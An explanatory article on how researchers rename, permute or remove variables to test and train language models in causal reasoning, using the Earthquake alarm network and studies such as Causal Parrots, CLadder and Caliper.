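# Renaming and omitting variables to test and train language models in causal reasoning

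## Causal graphs, causal questions and shortcuts

Causal reasoning means working out what causes what, and what would happen if someone changed something. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn from vast amounts of text, which states many causal facts outright. A model may therefore correctly output that smoking causes cancer without reasoning about causes, because the two names are enough to retrieve the answer. To tell retrieval from reasoning, researchers rename the variables in a problem, shuffle the names among them or leave some variables out, then check whether the model's answers change as they should. The altered problems can also be used for training. In *CARE*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model on thousands of them to weaken its reliance on names.

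### The Earthquake network

Most of the ideas fit into one small example. A house in Los Angeles has a new burglar alarm. Burglars set it off, and now and then a minor earthquake does too. Two neighbours, John and Mary, have promised to phone the owner at work if they hear it. Five yes-or-no variables describe the situation, and four arrows connect them:

- Burglary → Alarm
- Earthquake → Alarm
- Alarm → JohnCalls
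- Alarm → MaryCalls

This is a causal graph, a diagram of variables joined by arrows that run from each direct cause to its effect. It has no cycles, so following the arrows never leads back to the start. Papers often call it a "DAG", for directed acyclic graph. Korb and Nicholson use this example in their textbook and trace it to the computer scientist Judea Pearl's 1988 work. The example has since become a standard test case called Earthquake.

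An arrow in the graph shows only a direct effect. A burglary makes a call from Mary more likely, but there is no arrow from Burglary to MaryCalls because the burglary affects her only through the alarm. The missing arrows are therefore claims too. *Probabilistic Reasoning*, the chapter of Russell and Norvig's artificial-intelligence textbook that tells the story, lists these claims: the neighbours do not see burglaries, do not notice small earthquakes, and do not confer before phoning.

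A structural causal model adds to the graph a rule for computing each variable:

$$X_i = f_i(PA_i, N_i)$$

Here $PA_i$ stands for the parents of $X_i$ (the variables with arrows into it) and $N_i$ for noise, meaning every influence that the graph leaves out. The noise terms are mutually independent. For the alarm, the parents are Burglary and Earthquake, and the noise includes the textbook's examples of high humidity, cut wires and a dead mouse stuck inside the bell. The noise term for John includes a ringing telephone that he mistakes for the alarm, and the one for Mary includes her loud music.

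Because the noise terms are independent, the probability of any complete situation is a product with one factor per variable:

$$P(B,E,A,J,M) = P(B)\,P(E)\,P(A \mid B,E)\,P(J \mid A)\,P(M \mid A)$$

Filling this in takes ten numbers, whereas an unrestricted table over five yes-or-no variables would need 31. A University of Miami course page lists the textbook's values. A burglary has probability 0.001 and an earthquake 0.002. The alarm sounds with probability 0.95 if both happen, 0.94 for a burglary alone, 0.29 for an earthquake alone and 0.001 for neither. John phones with probability 0.90 if the alarm sounds and 0.05 if it does not. Mary phones with probability 0.70 if it sounds and 0.01 if it does not. The probability that the alarm sounds without a burglary or an earthquake, and that both neighbours phone, is then 0.999 × 0.998 × 0.001 × 0.90 × 0.70, or about 0.0006.

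### Two tasks and three levels of question

Researchers set language models two different tasks with material like this. In causal discovery, the model has to infer the graph from data. The prompt might give the five variable names and 200 rows of yes-or-no records, one row per day, and ask which variable causes which. The correct reply is the list of four arrows. Statisticians have had algorithms for this task for decades. Those algorithms ignore the column headings, so they would return the same graph if the columns were renamed.

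In causal question answering, the model reads premises in ordinary prose and answers a question about them. For example, the premises might be that a burglary or an earthquake can set off the alarm, that a burglary affects Mary's phoning only through the alarm, and that the owner disconnects the alarm. The question might be whether a burglary still makes a call from Mary more likely. The answer is no, and it follows from the premises without any data.

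In *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, Pearl (2018) sorts causal questions into three increasingly demanding levels and argues that answering a question requires information from its own level or a higher one.

- Observation: what does seeing one thing tell us about another?
- Intervention: what happens if somebody sets a variable by force?
- Counterfactual: what would have happened, in a case that has already turned out one way, had something been different?

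The alarm example shows how much the first two can differ. If the owner learns that the alarm is ringing, the probability of a burglary rises from 0.1% to about 37%, using the textbook's numbers. If a technician sets the alarm off on purpose, the probability stays at 0.1%, because setting off an alarm doesn't cause burglaries. *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes computing an intervention by deleting every arrow into the variable that was set and then calculating the probabilities in the remaining graph. Pearl writes the result as $P(\text{Burglary} \mid do(\text{Alarm}))$ to distinguish it from the ordinary conditional probability.

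Counterfactuals require more information than interventions. Suppose the alarm rang last night and John phoned. Would he have phoned if it had stayed silent? The figure of 0.05 is the probability that he phones on an average silent night, but the answer for last night depends on whether his telephone was also ringing. Answering therefore requires the noise term and the rule $f_i$, which is why *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (2023) assigns counterfactuals to structural causal models, while a causal graph with its probabilities is enough for interventions.

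### Why data may leave an arrow's direction open

Causal discovery tries to get from a table of records, which is first-level information, to a causal graph, which answers second-level questions. Data alone do not always support that step. Consider a table with two columns, Alarm and JohnCalls. In one possible graph, Alarm → JohnCalls, the alarm sounds with probability 0.0025, and John phones with probability 0.90 if it does and 0.05 if it does not. In the other, JohnCalls → Alarm, John phones with probability 0.052, and the alarm then sounds with probability 0.043 if he has phoned and 0.0003 if he has not. Up to rounding, both graphs give the same probabilities to all four combinations of alarm and call, so more rows cannot show which is right. But disconnecting the alarm would make John phone less often under the first graph and would not affect his phoning under the second.

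Two causal graphs are Markov equivalent when they imply the same conditional independences, so independence patterns can't tell them apart. X and Y are conditionally independent given Z if, once Z is known, knowing X doesn't help predict Y. *Equivalence class selection of categorical graphical models* (2021) cites a test for Markov equivalence by Verma and Pearl. The two graphs must connect the same pairs of variables, ignoring the direction of the arrows, and contain the same v-structures. A v-structure consists of two causes with arrows to a common effect and no arrow between the causes.

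The survey *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery* (2026) points out that the chains X → Z → Y and X ← Z ← Y and the fork X ← Z → Y are all equivalent, whereas X → Z ← Y produces a distinct pattern of conditional independence in the data.

In the Earthquake network, the directions of all four arrows can be recovered from enough data, assuming that no hidden variable drives two of the five variables and that the independences in the data reflect the graph. Burglary → Alarm ← Earthquake is a v-structure, and reversing any one of the four arrows would either destroy it or create a new one, so no other graph is equivalent. Without the Earthquake column, the v-structure disappears, and four different graphs over the remaining variables fit the data equally well.

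The condition of having enough data is not always met. With the textbook's probabilities, about two in three tables of 200 days contain no earthquake. Anyone who knows what the variable names mean can still infer that alarms don't cause earthquakes. Such background knowledge is legitimate in science, but it makes the effect of the names hard to control for in a test.

### Scoring a predicted graph

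Dong and colleagues score a predicted graph by comparing its arrows with the true ones. Precision is the share of predicted arrows that are correct. Recall is the share of true arrows that the prediction contains. F1 is their harmonic mean:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

It runs from 0, when no arrow is right, to 1, when the prediction matches the true graph exactly.

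Suppose a model, given the Earthquake data, returns five arrows. Burglary → Alarm, Earthquake → Alarm and Alarm → JohnCalls are correct. MaryCalls → Alarm is backwards, and JohnCalls → MaryCalls does not exist. Precision is 3/5 (0.60), recall is 3/4 (0.75) and F1 is 0.67. The backwards arrow lowers precision because it is wrong, and recall is lower because the true arrow, Alarm → MaryCalls, is missing. A model that returned only the three correct arrows would have an F1 of 0.86.

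A drawback of this scoring method is that it compares the prediction with a single true graph. When the data don't determine the direction of an edge, a solver that uses only the data must guess or lose points. A solver that can also use the meanings of the variable names has an advantage unrelated to how well it analyzes the data.

### Shortcuts and altered problems

A shortcut is a cue that gives the right answer on familiar items but is not what the task is meant to test. For example, *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (Feder, Keith and colleagues, 2021) describes a classifier that predicts a diagnosis from patients' records. Hospitals differ in how common the condition is and in how their staff format the notes, so during training the formatting helps to predict the diagnosis. The classifier learns to rely on the formatting, and its accuracy falls on records from hospitals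 outside its training data.

In causal discovery, variable names can act as a shortcut, just as formatting can. Dong and colleagues give the example of a dataset with columns for income, education, smoking and life expectancy. A language model will tend to report that education causes income, whatever the rows contain. On real data this habit may do little visible harm, because the names and the rows usually suggest the same answer. An ordinary test misses the habit for the same reason. On the Earthquake data, for example, a model will give the same four arrows whether it infers them from the rows or remembers them from the textbook.

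Altering the problem separates the two. In augmentation, researchers add altered copies of training items to the training set. The alteration determines each copy's correct answer, so nobody has to label the copies by hand. The two alterations that matter most here are easy to make on the Earthquake network. The table lists the correct arrows before and after each, but the entries in its last column do not correspond row by row to the others.

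| Original | Names Earthquake and Alarm exchanged | Alarm removed |
|---|---|---|
| Burglary → Alarm | Burglary → Earthquake | Burglary → JohnCalls |
| Earthquake → Alarm | Alarm → Earthquake | Burglary → MaryCalls |
| Alarm → JohnCalls | Earthquake → JohnCalls | Earthquake → JohnCalls |
| Alarm → MaryCalls | Earthquake → MaryCalls | Earthquake → MaryCalls |

In the exchange, which Dong and colleagues use as their own illustration, the column that recorded the alarm is now headed Earthquake, and the column that recorded the earthquake is headed Alarm. The records are unchanged, so they support Alarm → Earthquake, which is absurd as a claim about the world but correct for this table. The exchange is meant to show whether a model's answer follows the data or the names. The familiar graph and the correct one now share no arrow, so a model that repeats the textbook graph scores an F1 of 0, while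 an algorithm that ignores headings does exactly as well as before.

Removing Alarm changes the causal problem, not just its wording. Burglary becomes a direct cause of JohnCalls, because "direct" only means direct relative to the other variables in the graph. With the textbook's numbers, John calls with probability 0.85 if there is a burglary and 0.05 if there is none. The missing alarm also still affects both neighbours' calls, so they remain correlated in a way that the four new arrows don't represent. Feder and colleagues draw this kind of leftover connection as a dotted two-headed arrow.

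Removing Alarm is meant to show whether a model works out how the remaining variables relate or copies arrows it remembers. All four familiar arrows touch Alarm, so none is left to copy. However, removal is an easier test than the exchange in one way, because the remaining variables keep their correct names. A model could guess from common sense that burglaries lead to phone calls without looking at the data.

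## Why variable names can supply the answer

A model can guess that burglaries lead to phone calls because people have written a great deal about burglars, alarms and neighbours, and the model learned from what they wrote. Most of its training consists of predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the tokens before it. For a text of $T$ tokens, training adjusts the model to reduce

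$$-\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

This total falls when the model gives a higher probability to the token that comes next. If thousands of documents contain the sentence "smoking causes lung cancer", the model can lower the total by learning that sentence, without any records of individual smokers.

### How often the training text contains the answer

Most companies keep their training text private, so outsiders can rarely check how much of its causal knowledge a model could have copied. In *From Pre-training Corpora to Large Language Models*, Feng, Qu and colleagues (2024) used two models whose training text is public, OLMo and BLOOM. They found "smoking causes lung cancer" 13,652 times in OLMo's text and "lung cancer causes smoking" 99 times. Across all the relations they searched for, correct statements were on average 12 times as common as incorrect ones.

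They then asked OLMo about pairs of variables by name, without giving it any data. Its average accuracy on whole graphs rose with the number of times the training text contained the correct statement (a correlation of 0.85). That correlation is based on a handful of frequency bands, and famous relations may be easier to guess for other reasons. So Feng and colleagues also invented 100 causal relations between things that don't exist, with names such as "blaonge" and "goloneke", inserted them into ordinary documents up to 1,000 times each, and trained OLMo further on those documents. Accuracy again rose with frequency, with a correlation of 0.97. This experiment is more convincing because OLMo could learn the invented relations only from the repeated statements.

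Raw data are probably much rarer in training text than conclusions drawn from data. An article about smoking reports the researchers' conclusions, and perhaps a summary table, but seldom the thousands of rows of data behind them. Feng and colleagues counted sentences, not tables, so how much rarer raw data are is a guess. Even when a prompt contains a table, the model receives the numbers as strings of tokens, whereas a statistical algorithm does arithmetic on them. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Cannot Discover Causality, and Should Be Restricted to Non-Decisional Support*, argue that converting numbers to tokens can distort numerical information.

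Wu and colleagues go further and argue that language models have no theoretical basis for identifying causes, because next-token training breaks the probability of a text into factors that follow word order, while a causal graph breaks a probability into factors that follow the arrows. This seems too strong. The word-order formula is an identity that holds for any sequence, so it can't rule anything out. In their example, rain wets the ground and the wet ground makes people walk carefully. A model does condition on "rain" when it predicts the careful walking, but it can still learn that rain makes no further difference once the ground is wet. Next-token training does explain why models recall common causal facts so easily.

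### The causal parrots argument

Zečević, Willig and colleagues (2023) ask in *Causal Parrots* how a language model, which observes only text, can answer some questions about interventions correctly. A theorem about Pearl's three levels implies that observations can't settle such questions without added causal assumptions. The researchers propose that the text a model observes already includes causal facts. A scientist can infer that altitude affects temperature by measuring both in many cities, but a model can pick up the same conclusion from an encyclopedia article.

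Their worked example concerns countries' chocolate consumption and their number of Nobel laureates. The two are strongly correlated, presumably because wealth increases both. In a simplified version, a fair coin decides whether a country is rich. A rich country eats a lot of chocolate if a second coin lands heads, and has many laureates if a third coin does. Other countries eat little chocolate and have few laureates. Half of the countries that eat a lot of chocolate then have many laureates, compared with a quarter of all countries. Forcing a country to eat a lot of chocolate would leave its chance of having many laureates at a quarter. Nobody could work this out from the figures for chocolate and laureates alone, but a reader who has seen the sentence "wealth causes both" can.

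Zečević and colleagues formalise the idea by treating that sentence as a variable whose value is a causal graph. They call a structural causal model "meta" with respect to another if observing the first is enough to answer questions about interventions in the second. On this view, training text contains many observations from meta models. Statements of causal facts correlate with questions about those facts because both reflect the same reality, and a language model can learn the correlation. They conjecture that a language model answers a causal question correctly only because the fact appeared in its training data and repeating it minimises the training error, which is why they call such models "causal parrots".

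The word "only" is the conjecture's weak point. Feng and colleagues later used invented relations to show that repetition is sufficient for a correct answer, but they did not show that it is necessary. Some of Zečević and colleagues' own results also fit the conjecture badly. When they gave GPT-4 premises about Quab, Blaong and Wahrg, imaginary things that no encyclopedia describes, it answered all six questions correctly. Zečević and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may have trained on an earlier version of their questions, but they call this speculation.

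Zečević and colleagues also ran an early renaming experiment, now mainly of historical interest because the models it used, GPT-3, Luminous and OPT, have long been superseded. They gave the models no data, only questions such as "Does X cause Y?" for each pair of variables in a small health graph of age, nutrition, health and mobility. They then replaced some names with near-synonyms. Luminous predicted fewer arrows when "mobility" became "fitness", and GPT-3 predicted more when "age" became "aging".

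They call the overall pattern arbitrary, and it's hard to conclude much from it. Fitness is a broader idea than mobility, so some change might be justified. GPT-3's graphs also shifted when only the wording of the question changed. Still, swapping "age" for "aging" should hardly matter to someone thinking about the causes of ill health, though it may matter a lot to a system that matches phrases.

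A variable's name helps a model only when people have written about the thing it names. When Zečević and colleagues asked GPT-4 about the Earthquake network, it replied that it had no information about John or Mary, and it either predicted no connection for them or declined to answer.

### Stories that contradict familiar facts

A model asked only about bare variable names has to rely on them. A test is more revealing when the prompt contains the answer and what the model remembers contradicts it. *LLMs Struggle to Balance Reasoning and World Knowledge in Causal Narrative Understanding* (Yamin, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) uses short stories built for this purpose. In one, a stressful job causes lack of sleep, which causes increased happiness, which improves the person's cognitive function. The stressful job therefore leads to happiness in the story, but a model that relies on common knowledge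 will answer no when asked whether it does.

The researchers repeated the test with causal chains of three to nine events from CauseNet, a database of causal claims extracted from Wikipedia and other web pages. GPT-4o wrote the sentences for some stories, and the researchers joined sentences from the original sources for others. To find conflicts with remembered facts, they asked the model separately whether one event typically affects the other and whether such an effect would be atypical. A "no" to the first question and a "yes" to the second counted as a conflict. About 5% of the relations qualified, such as a path from streambank erosion to higher prices. The researchers collected 100 stories with a conflict and 100 without.

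The table gives GPT-4o's accuracy in per cent when the researchers asked it to answer directly, to think step by step, or to write out the whole causal chain, from which they read off the answer.

| Sentences | Remembered facts | Direct | Step by step | Written-out chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By GPT-4o | No conflict | 99.8 | 99.6 | 99.9 |
| By GPT-4o | Conflict | 67.2 | 73.1 | 98.7 |
| From the web | No conflict | 90.9 | 89.2 | 97.9 |
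| From the web | Conflict | 52.1 | 57.6 | 93.2 |

For conflicting pairs in stories made of web sentences, GPT-4o's direct answers were barely better than chance. Graduate students who read samples of the stories recovered the exact chain about 98% of the time, so unclear stories weren't the problem. Conflicting pairs may be further apart in their chains than other pairs, which would make them harder anyway, but this is unlikely to account for a fall of more than 30 points.

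Some of the improvement from 52% to 93% in the last column may come from the answer format. The model had to put all the events into a single chain, so it couldn't leave out implausible links and only had to get the order right. Even so, the result shows that GPT-4o could extract the sequence of events from the text but often failed to use it when asked about a single pair.

*Causality for Natural Language Processing* (Jin, 2024) describes related work on what happens inside a model in such cases. One mechanism recalls a fact, another copies from the prompt, and the two compete until one dominates the output.

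Yamin and colleagues also tested other models on their fully artificial stories. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did far worse on conflicting facts than the smaller Llama models, possibly because they were trained on more text. GPT-5 Thinking, which reasons at length before answering, did much better. So the failure isn't inherent to language models, although Yamin and colleagues didn't test GPT-5 on the CauseNet stories.

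### Order of mention

Models can also use the order of events in a story as a shortcut. Yamin and colleagues wrote some stories with explicit causal wording but put each effect before its cause. One opens with a charity fundraiser that a successful wine tasting made possible, then explains that an art exhibition had led to the wine tasting. GPT-4o did very well on stories told forwards and much worse on these, apparently because it tended to treat whatever came first as the cause. Reading the answer from a written-out causal chain was about 50% more accurate than asking the model directly, but the gain disappeared when the researchers put that chain in the prompt alongside the story. GPT-5 Thinking closed the accuracy gap between forward and backward stories.

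An earlier experiment isolates this habit from remembered facts. In *LLMs Are Prone to Fallacies in Causal Inference*, Joshi, Saparov and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama 2 on sentences about fictional events with names like "event1" and "event2". They trained one version only on sentences that mentioned the cause first, such as "event1 preceded event2", and another on sentences that stated the same facts with the effect first, such as "event2 followed event1".

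They then tested whether each version picked out the true cause. The version trained with causes first was right 92.59% of the time when the test sentence also put the cause first ("event1 causes event2"), but only 1.85% of the time when it put the effect first ("event2 is caused by event1"). The other version scored 0% and 100% on the same two sentence forms. The models had learned the order of events in a sentence but very little about their order in time.

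Joshi and colleagues largely fixed this by adding paraphrases that reversed the order of mention. Altering even 10% of the training set reduced the habit. But this exposed another error, in which the model treated "happened earlier" as if it meant "caused". Meaningless names remove the help that comes from remembered facts but leave the order of mention unchanged, so a careful test has to vary both. Training that removes one shortcut may also just lead a model to use another.

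### Names as prior knowledge

Using variable names is legitimate in principle. Kıcıman, Ness and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Reasoning and Large Language Models*, treat the knowledge a model gets from names as a useful input that data can't supply. According to Feng and colleagues, Kıcıman's team found that GPT-3 and GPT-4 beat the best statistical methods on several public datasets. One of the team's tests used the Tübingen collection of cause-effect pairs, which includes altitude and temperature.

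Critics have discounted these scores because GPT-4 may have remembered the benchmark. After seeing part of the Tübingen table, it could reproduce 61% of the rest. Zečević and colleagues also point out that some of the "correct" directions are only educated guesses. But the basic argument still holds, because a model can use the names to determine a direction that the data leave open, as with Alarm and JohnCalls.

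Bayes' rule shows how to combine such knowledge with data. For two candidate graphs $G_1$ and $G_2$ and data $D$,

$$\frac{P(G_1 \mid D)}{P(G_2 \mid D)} = \frac{P(G_1)}{P(G_2)} \times \frac{P(D \mid G_1)}{P(D \mid G_2)}$$

Let $G_1$ contain Earthquake → Alarm and $G_2$ contain Alarm → Earthquake. Suppose the variable names justify odds of 99 to 1 for $G_1$ before seeing any data. Suppose also that a table with all five columns, which can therefore provide evidence about the direction, is 20 times as probable under $G_2$. The new odds are 99/20, or 4.95 to 1, so $G_1$ still has a probability of about 83% and it is correct to keep favoring it. A second, independent table of the same strength would bring the odds to 99/400 and the probability of $G_1$ to about 20%, so it would then be correct to favor $G_2$. A model that only repeats the familiar graph would still answer $G_1$ after a hundred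 such tables.

Now suppose someone has warned us that the column headings may be shuffled at random. The names then provide no evidence about the arrow's direction, so the starting odds are 1 to 1, and the first table alone gives the reverse arrow a probability of about 95%. If a test exchanges Earthquake and Alarm but has a short table and no warning in the prompt, a model that answers Earthquake → Alarm may just be relying on the headings, which is usually sensible. A fair test either includes the warning or supplies enough data to outweigh any reasonable trust in the names.

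Wu and colleagues object to any use of a language model's judgements as prior knowledge, even when the data can overrule them. Such methods typically take a score for fitting the data and add a bonus for agreeing with the language model. Adding the two is valid if the bonus is the logarithm of a real probability, but usually a preset rule has converted the model's "yes" into a number.

The objection is reasonable, because the result depends heavily on the prior odds. If the odds in the example had been 9 to 1, the probability of $G_1$ after the first table would be 31%, and at 999 to 1 it would be 98%. Wu and colleagues would let the language model suggest which graphs to try, then use only the data to choose among them. That protects against bad priors, but when the only variables are Alarm and JohnCalls, it also discards the only information that could settle the causal direction.

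Whether using the names is a shortcut therefore depends on what the person asking wants to know. A doctor with 200 patient records who wonders which of two correlated measurements affects the other should use all existing medical knowledge about them, so a model that draws on this knowledge when it sees the names is helping her. If she wants to know whether the records support a claim that contradicts the textbooks, a model that repeats the textbooks doesn't help, even if the textbooks are right. The CauseNet stories are an example of the second case because the prompts asked what was true "according to the hypothetical narrative", so GPT-4o had no good reason to use its knowledge of the real world.

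## How to rename variables without changing the problem

The CauseNet stories kept familiar names but used premises that contradicted what those names suggest. Renaming instead changes the names and keeps the premises or data the same, so a model that relies on names either loses its cue or is misled by the new names. The comparison is meaningful only if researchers know the correct answer to the renamed problem.

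### What has to stay the same

Written questions for this purpose usually come from CLadder, a set of 10,112 yes-or-no questions covering all three of Pearl's levels. Jin describes starting from a causal graph and a query, writing a symbolic question, computing the answer with a program and only then translating the question into English. Changing the English names therefore shouldn't affect the answer.

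Yu and Zhou (2026), in *Caliper*, make this precise. They write a question as

$$q = \langle M, \phi, Q, t, y^{\star} \rangle$$

where $M$ is the structural causal model, $\phi$ assigns an English name to each variable, $Q$ is the query, $t$ is the type of query and $y^{\star}$ is the gold answer, meaning the one that the benchmark counts as correct. A renaming $T$ replaces $\phi$ and nothing else. The causal graph, the probabilities, the query and the gold answer all stay fixed. A reasoner $R$ that uses only the model and the query must then answer both versions alike:

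$$R(q) = R(T(q)) \quad \text{for every } q$$

If a model answers the original and renamed questions differently, the change of names must have affected its answers. The renaming gap is the model's accuracy on the original questions minus its accuracy on the renamed ones, in percentage points. A gap of zero is weaker evidence than a large gap, because a model that answers "no" to every question also has a gap of zero.

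The gold answers are not always reliable. Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Universal Causal Reasoner*, checked 50 CLadder questions by hand and found faults in eight. Five were ambiguous, two lacked information needed for the answer, and one had the wrong gold answer. In that question, "zuph" has a probability of 52%, and "uvzi" has a probability of 58% with zuph and 23% without it. The overall probability of uvzi is 0.52 × 0.58 + 0.48 × 0.23, or about 0.41, but the gold answer is that uvzi is more likely than not.

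If a question's gold answer is wrong, the renamed copy has the same error, so a model that solves the problem correctly is marked wrong on both versions and the accuracy gap between them doesn't change. Missing information can be more harmful. A model might guess it from a familiar name in the original, which it can't do in the renamed copy. This would widen the gap even though the question has no valid solution.

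### What different names remove or add

The choice of new names determines what a fall in accuracy means.

| New names | Example | Effect on the information | What a fall in accuracy suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placeholders | Alarm becomes X3 | Removes meaning | The model needed the meaning, or handles symbols badly |
| Random strings | XRAY becomes 4NWS | Removes meaning | The same, or trouble keeping track of odd strings |
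| Invented words | "zory affects gwet" | Removes meaning but keeps the grammar | The model needed the meaning |
| Synonyms | Asia becomes Visiting to Asia | Keeps meaning and may add some | The model reacted to wording, if the synonym is exact |
| Permuted real names | Earthquake and Alarm change places | Gives false information | The model lost useful meaning, followed misleading names, or both |
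| Unrelated real names | "ear shape affects lung tar deposits" | Gives irrelevant or false information | The same |

CLadder already includes two of these kinds. According to *CRAwDAD* (2025), the set has one version with ordinary names, another with unrelated real names and a third with invented words. The third version can also serve as a control. If accuracy falls when X1 replaces "smoking", the cause might be the lost meaning or just the unfamiliar notation. Replacing an invented word such as "zory" with X1 removes no meaning, so any fall in accuracy would have to come from the notation. Yu and Zhou ran this control and found almost no gap in accuracy on average.

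Synonyms make a poor test because the new name is rarely exactly as informative as the old one. *CausalBN-Bench* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2024) replaced the variable names in standard causal networks with more descriptive ones, and most models' F1 scores rose. Scores changed little on two networks, Water and Mildew, whose original variable names are codes with no meaning outside the dataset.

Disguising a name while keeping its meaning may not prevent recall either. *LLM-Augmented Causal Discovery* (2026) describes an audit of obscured names in which the language model Claude rated several famous networks as easy to identify and matched obscured names to the originals. These ratings are the model's own estimates, however, and its scores for how much causal information the names leaked had little relation to how much a language model improved the predicted graphs.

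Permuting variable names takes away the help that the right names give a model and adds the harm that wrong names do. Comparing only original and permuted names measures the sum of these two effects. A third condition, with placeholders as names, can separate them. The difference between original names and placeholders estimates how much the right names help, and the difference between placeholders and permuted names estimates how much the wrong ones hurt.

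In *Variable names provide priors*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured both effects on predicting numbers from tables, not on inferring causes. They gave five language models a few example rows and scored the predictions by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always guessing the average. With five examples, correct names raised the median R² by 0.343 compared with no names. Shuffled names raised it by 0.046, and names from an unrelated field lowered it by 0.063. False names therefore removed nearly all the benefit of correct ones but did little further harm. Shuffled names may have helped slightly because they still reveal the table's subject.

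In a second experiment, Ma and colleagues used physical formulas with two inputs that were equal in every example, so the models could tell them apart only by name. Swapping the names reversed the relation that the models predicted. As the researchers added examples that contradicted the names, the predictions moved towards the examples, much as in the earlier calculation with Bayes' rule.

### Replacing names in a written question

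Yu and Zhou's procedure, also called Caliper, edits the text of a CLadder question in four steps.

1. Take the list of variable names that CLadder supplies with the question, keep those that occur in the text, and number them X1, X2 and so on in order of first appearance.
2. Add the variants of each name, including regular plurals and irregular ones such as "wives" for "wife".
3. Sort all the names and variants by length, longest first. "Tar deposit" then comes before any shorter name inside it, so the procedure can't replace "tar" alone and leave "deposit" behind.
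4. Replace each one wherever it occurs as a whole word, ignoring capitals. Leave numbers, causal verbs and words about probability alone.

One of their examples, slightly shortened here, lists the variables "drinking", "wife" and "alarm". "Wife" doesn't occur in the text, so it gets no number.

| Original | Renamed |
|---|---|
| People who do not drink coffee: the probability of ringing alarm is 42% | People who do not drink coffee: the probability of ringing X1 is 42% |
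| People who drink coffee: the probability of ringing alarm is 66% | People who drink coffee: the probability of ringing X1 is 66% |
| Will drinking coffee increase the chance of ringing alarm? | Will X2 coffee increase the chance of ringing X1? |

The gold answer is yes in both columns, but the renaming went wrong in two ways. The procedure replaced "drinking" but not "drink", so a reader has to guess that "X2 coffee" refers to the coffee drinking in the premises. It also left in "coffee" and "ringing", and "ringing" makes the original variable easy to guess. Qwen2.5-14B, a mid-sized open model, answered the original correctly with full confidence and the renamed version incorrectly with 55% confidence. The model may have failed because the familiar names were gone, or because it couldn't connect the question to the premises.

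Another, worse example concerns whether doctors assign patients to a drug treatment, whether the patients take all the assigned drugs, and whether they get freckles. "Drug" becomes X1, "treatment" X2 and "freckles" X3, so X1 appears in the descriptions of two different causal variables. The original question is whether taking the drugs increases the chance of freckles, but the printed renamed version is about the chance of X2, the treatment, instead of X3. If the models received that version, the query had changed and the invariance condition didn't hold, but it may only be a slip in the paper's appendix.

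Yu and Zhou acknowledge the broken grammar but argue that it isn't the main cause of the gap, because the gap is concentrated in certain question types and in familiar subjects. That argument is reasonable for the average, but they chose their three printed examples because the model's confidence fell furthest on them, and all three contain a fault of this kind.

The formal definition suggests a better method, which is to generate the question again from the causal model with new names instead of editing the finished English, as the procedure does. The new question could treat "drinks coffee" as a single unit and use phrases such as "X2 occurs" throughout.

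It is also important to rename every variable, because the remaining names can reveal the missing ones. *How Causality Bridges the Semantic Gap* (2026) develops a method for recovering missing names, based on the idea that a few named variables constrain the meaning of the unnamed ones connected to them. In the Earthquake network, anyone who sees that burglaries and earthquakes cause X3, and that X3 makes the neighbours phone, can guess that X3 is an alarm. Leftover adjectives can also reveal a variable's name. An example question in *Vernier* (Yu, 2026), which uses the same kind of renaming, is whether "ringing X3" is less likely than "silent X3".

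### Permuting names in a data table

Permuting names is simpler in a table of records because a table has no grammar to break. The headings move while the columns of data stay in place. Here is the earlier swap of Earthquake and Alarm, with the record of a day when a burglary set off the alarm and John phoned.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 | Column 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old heading | Burglary | Earthquake | Alarm | JohnCalls | MaryCalls |
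| New heading | Burglary | Alarm | Earthquake | JohnCalls | MaryCalls |
| Record | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Under the new headings, the same row records a burglary, an earthquake, no alarm and a call from John. Applying the same exchange to both ends of every arrow gives the new gold graph. In general, if a permutation $\sigma$ renames column $a$ to $\sigma(a)$, the arrow $a \to b$ becomes $\sigma(a) \to \sigma(b)$. Dong and colleagues follow this rule.

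Two mistakes would invalidate the test. The first is moving each column's data along with its heading, which only reorders the columns and leaves the familiar graph correct. The second is moving the headings without relabelling the gold graph to match. The scoring then rewards a model for reproducing the familiar graph and penalises one that analyses the data.

### Exchanges that test nothing

If a model recites the textbook graph, exchanging Earthquake and Alarm lowers its F1 to 0, but exchanging JohnCalls and MaryCalls leaves it at 1. The second exchange turns Alarm → JohnCalls into Alarm → MaryCalls and vice versa, so the set of arrows stays the same. It changes some probabilities, since John is more likely than Mary to phone when the alarm sounds, but a score based on arrows doesn't reflect that.

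The reciting model's score for any permutation is easy to derive. Let $E$ be the original set of arrows and $\sigma(E)$ the relabelled set. The model predicts $E$, and the correct answer is $\sigma(E)$. Both sets contain the same number of arrows, so precision and recall are equal, and so is their harmonic mean:

$$F_1 = \frac{|E \cap \sigma(E)|}{|E|}$$

Five names can be arranged in 120 ways. For the Earthquake network, they divide as follows.

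| Arrows shared with the familiar graph | F1 of a reciting model | Arrangements |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 52 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 48 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 16 |
| 4 | 1 | 4 |

The four arrangements in the last row leave the names unchanged, swap the two callers, swap Burglary and Earthquake, or make both swaps. A model that always recites the well-known graph, without looking at any data, scores an average of 0.20 over all 120 arrangements. This average is the recitation baseline. A model that scores 0.20 on randomly permuted Earthquake tables has shown no ability to use the records.

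A test should at least exclude the graph's automorphisms, or symmetries, which are the permutations for which $\sigma(E) = E$. A stricter test would keep only the 52 arrangements that share no arrow with the familiar graph, which lowers the recitation baseline to 0. This stricter set is less suitable for training, because a model could learn to avoid familiar arrows without learning to use the data.

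Some permutations change the arrows but don't test whether a model can infer the graph from the records. Suppose the table has only three columns, and the graph is Burglary → Alarm → JohnCalls. Swapping the names Burglary and JohnCalls gives JohnCalls → Alarm → Burglary. The two graphs share no arrow, so a model that recites the original graph scores 0, but the records can't be used to tell which graph is right because the two are Markov equivalent.

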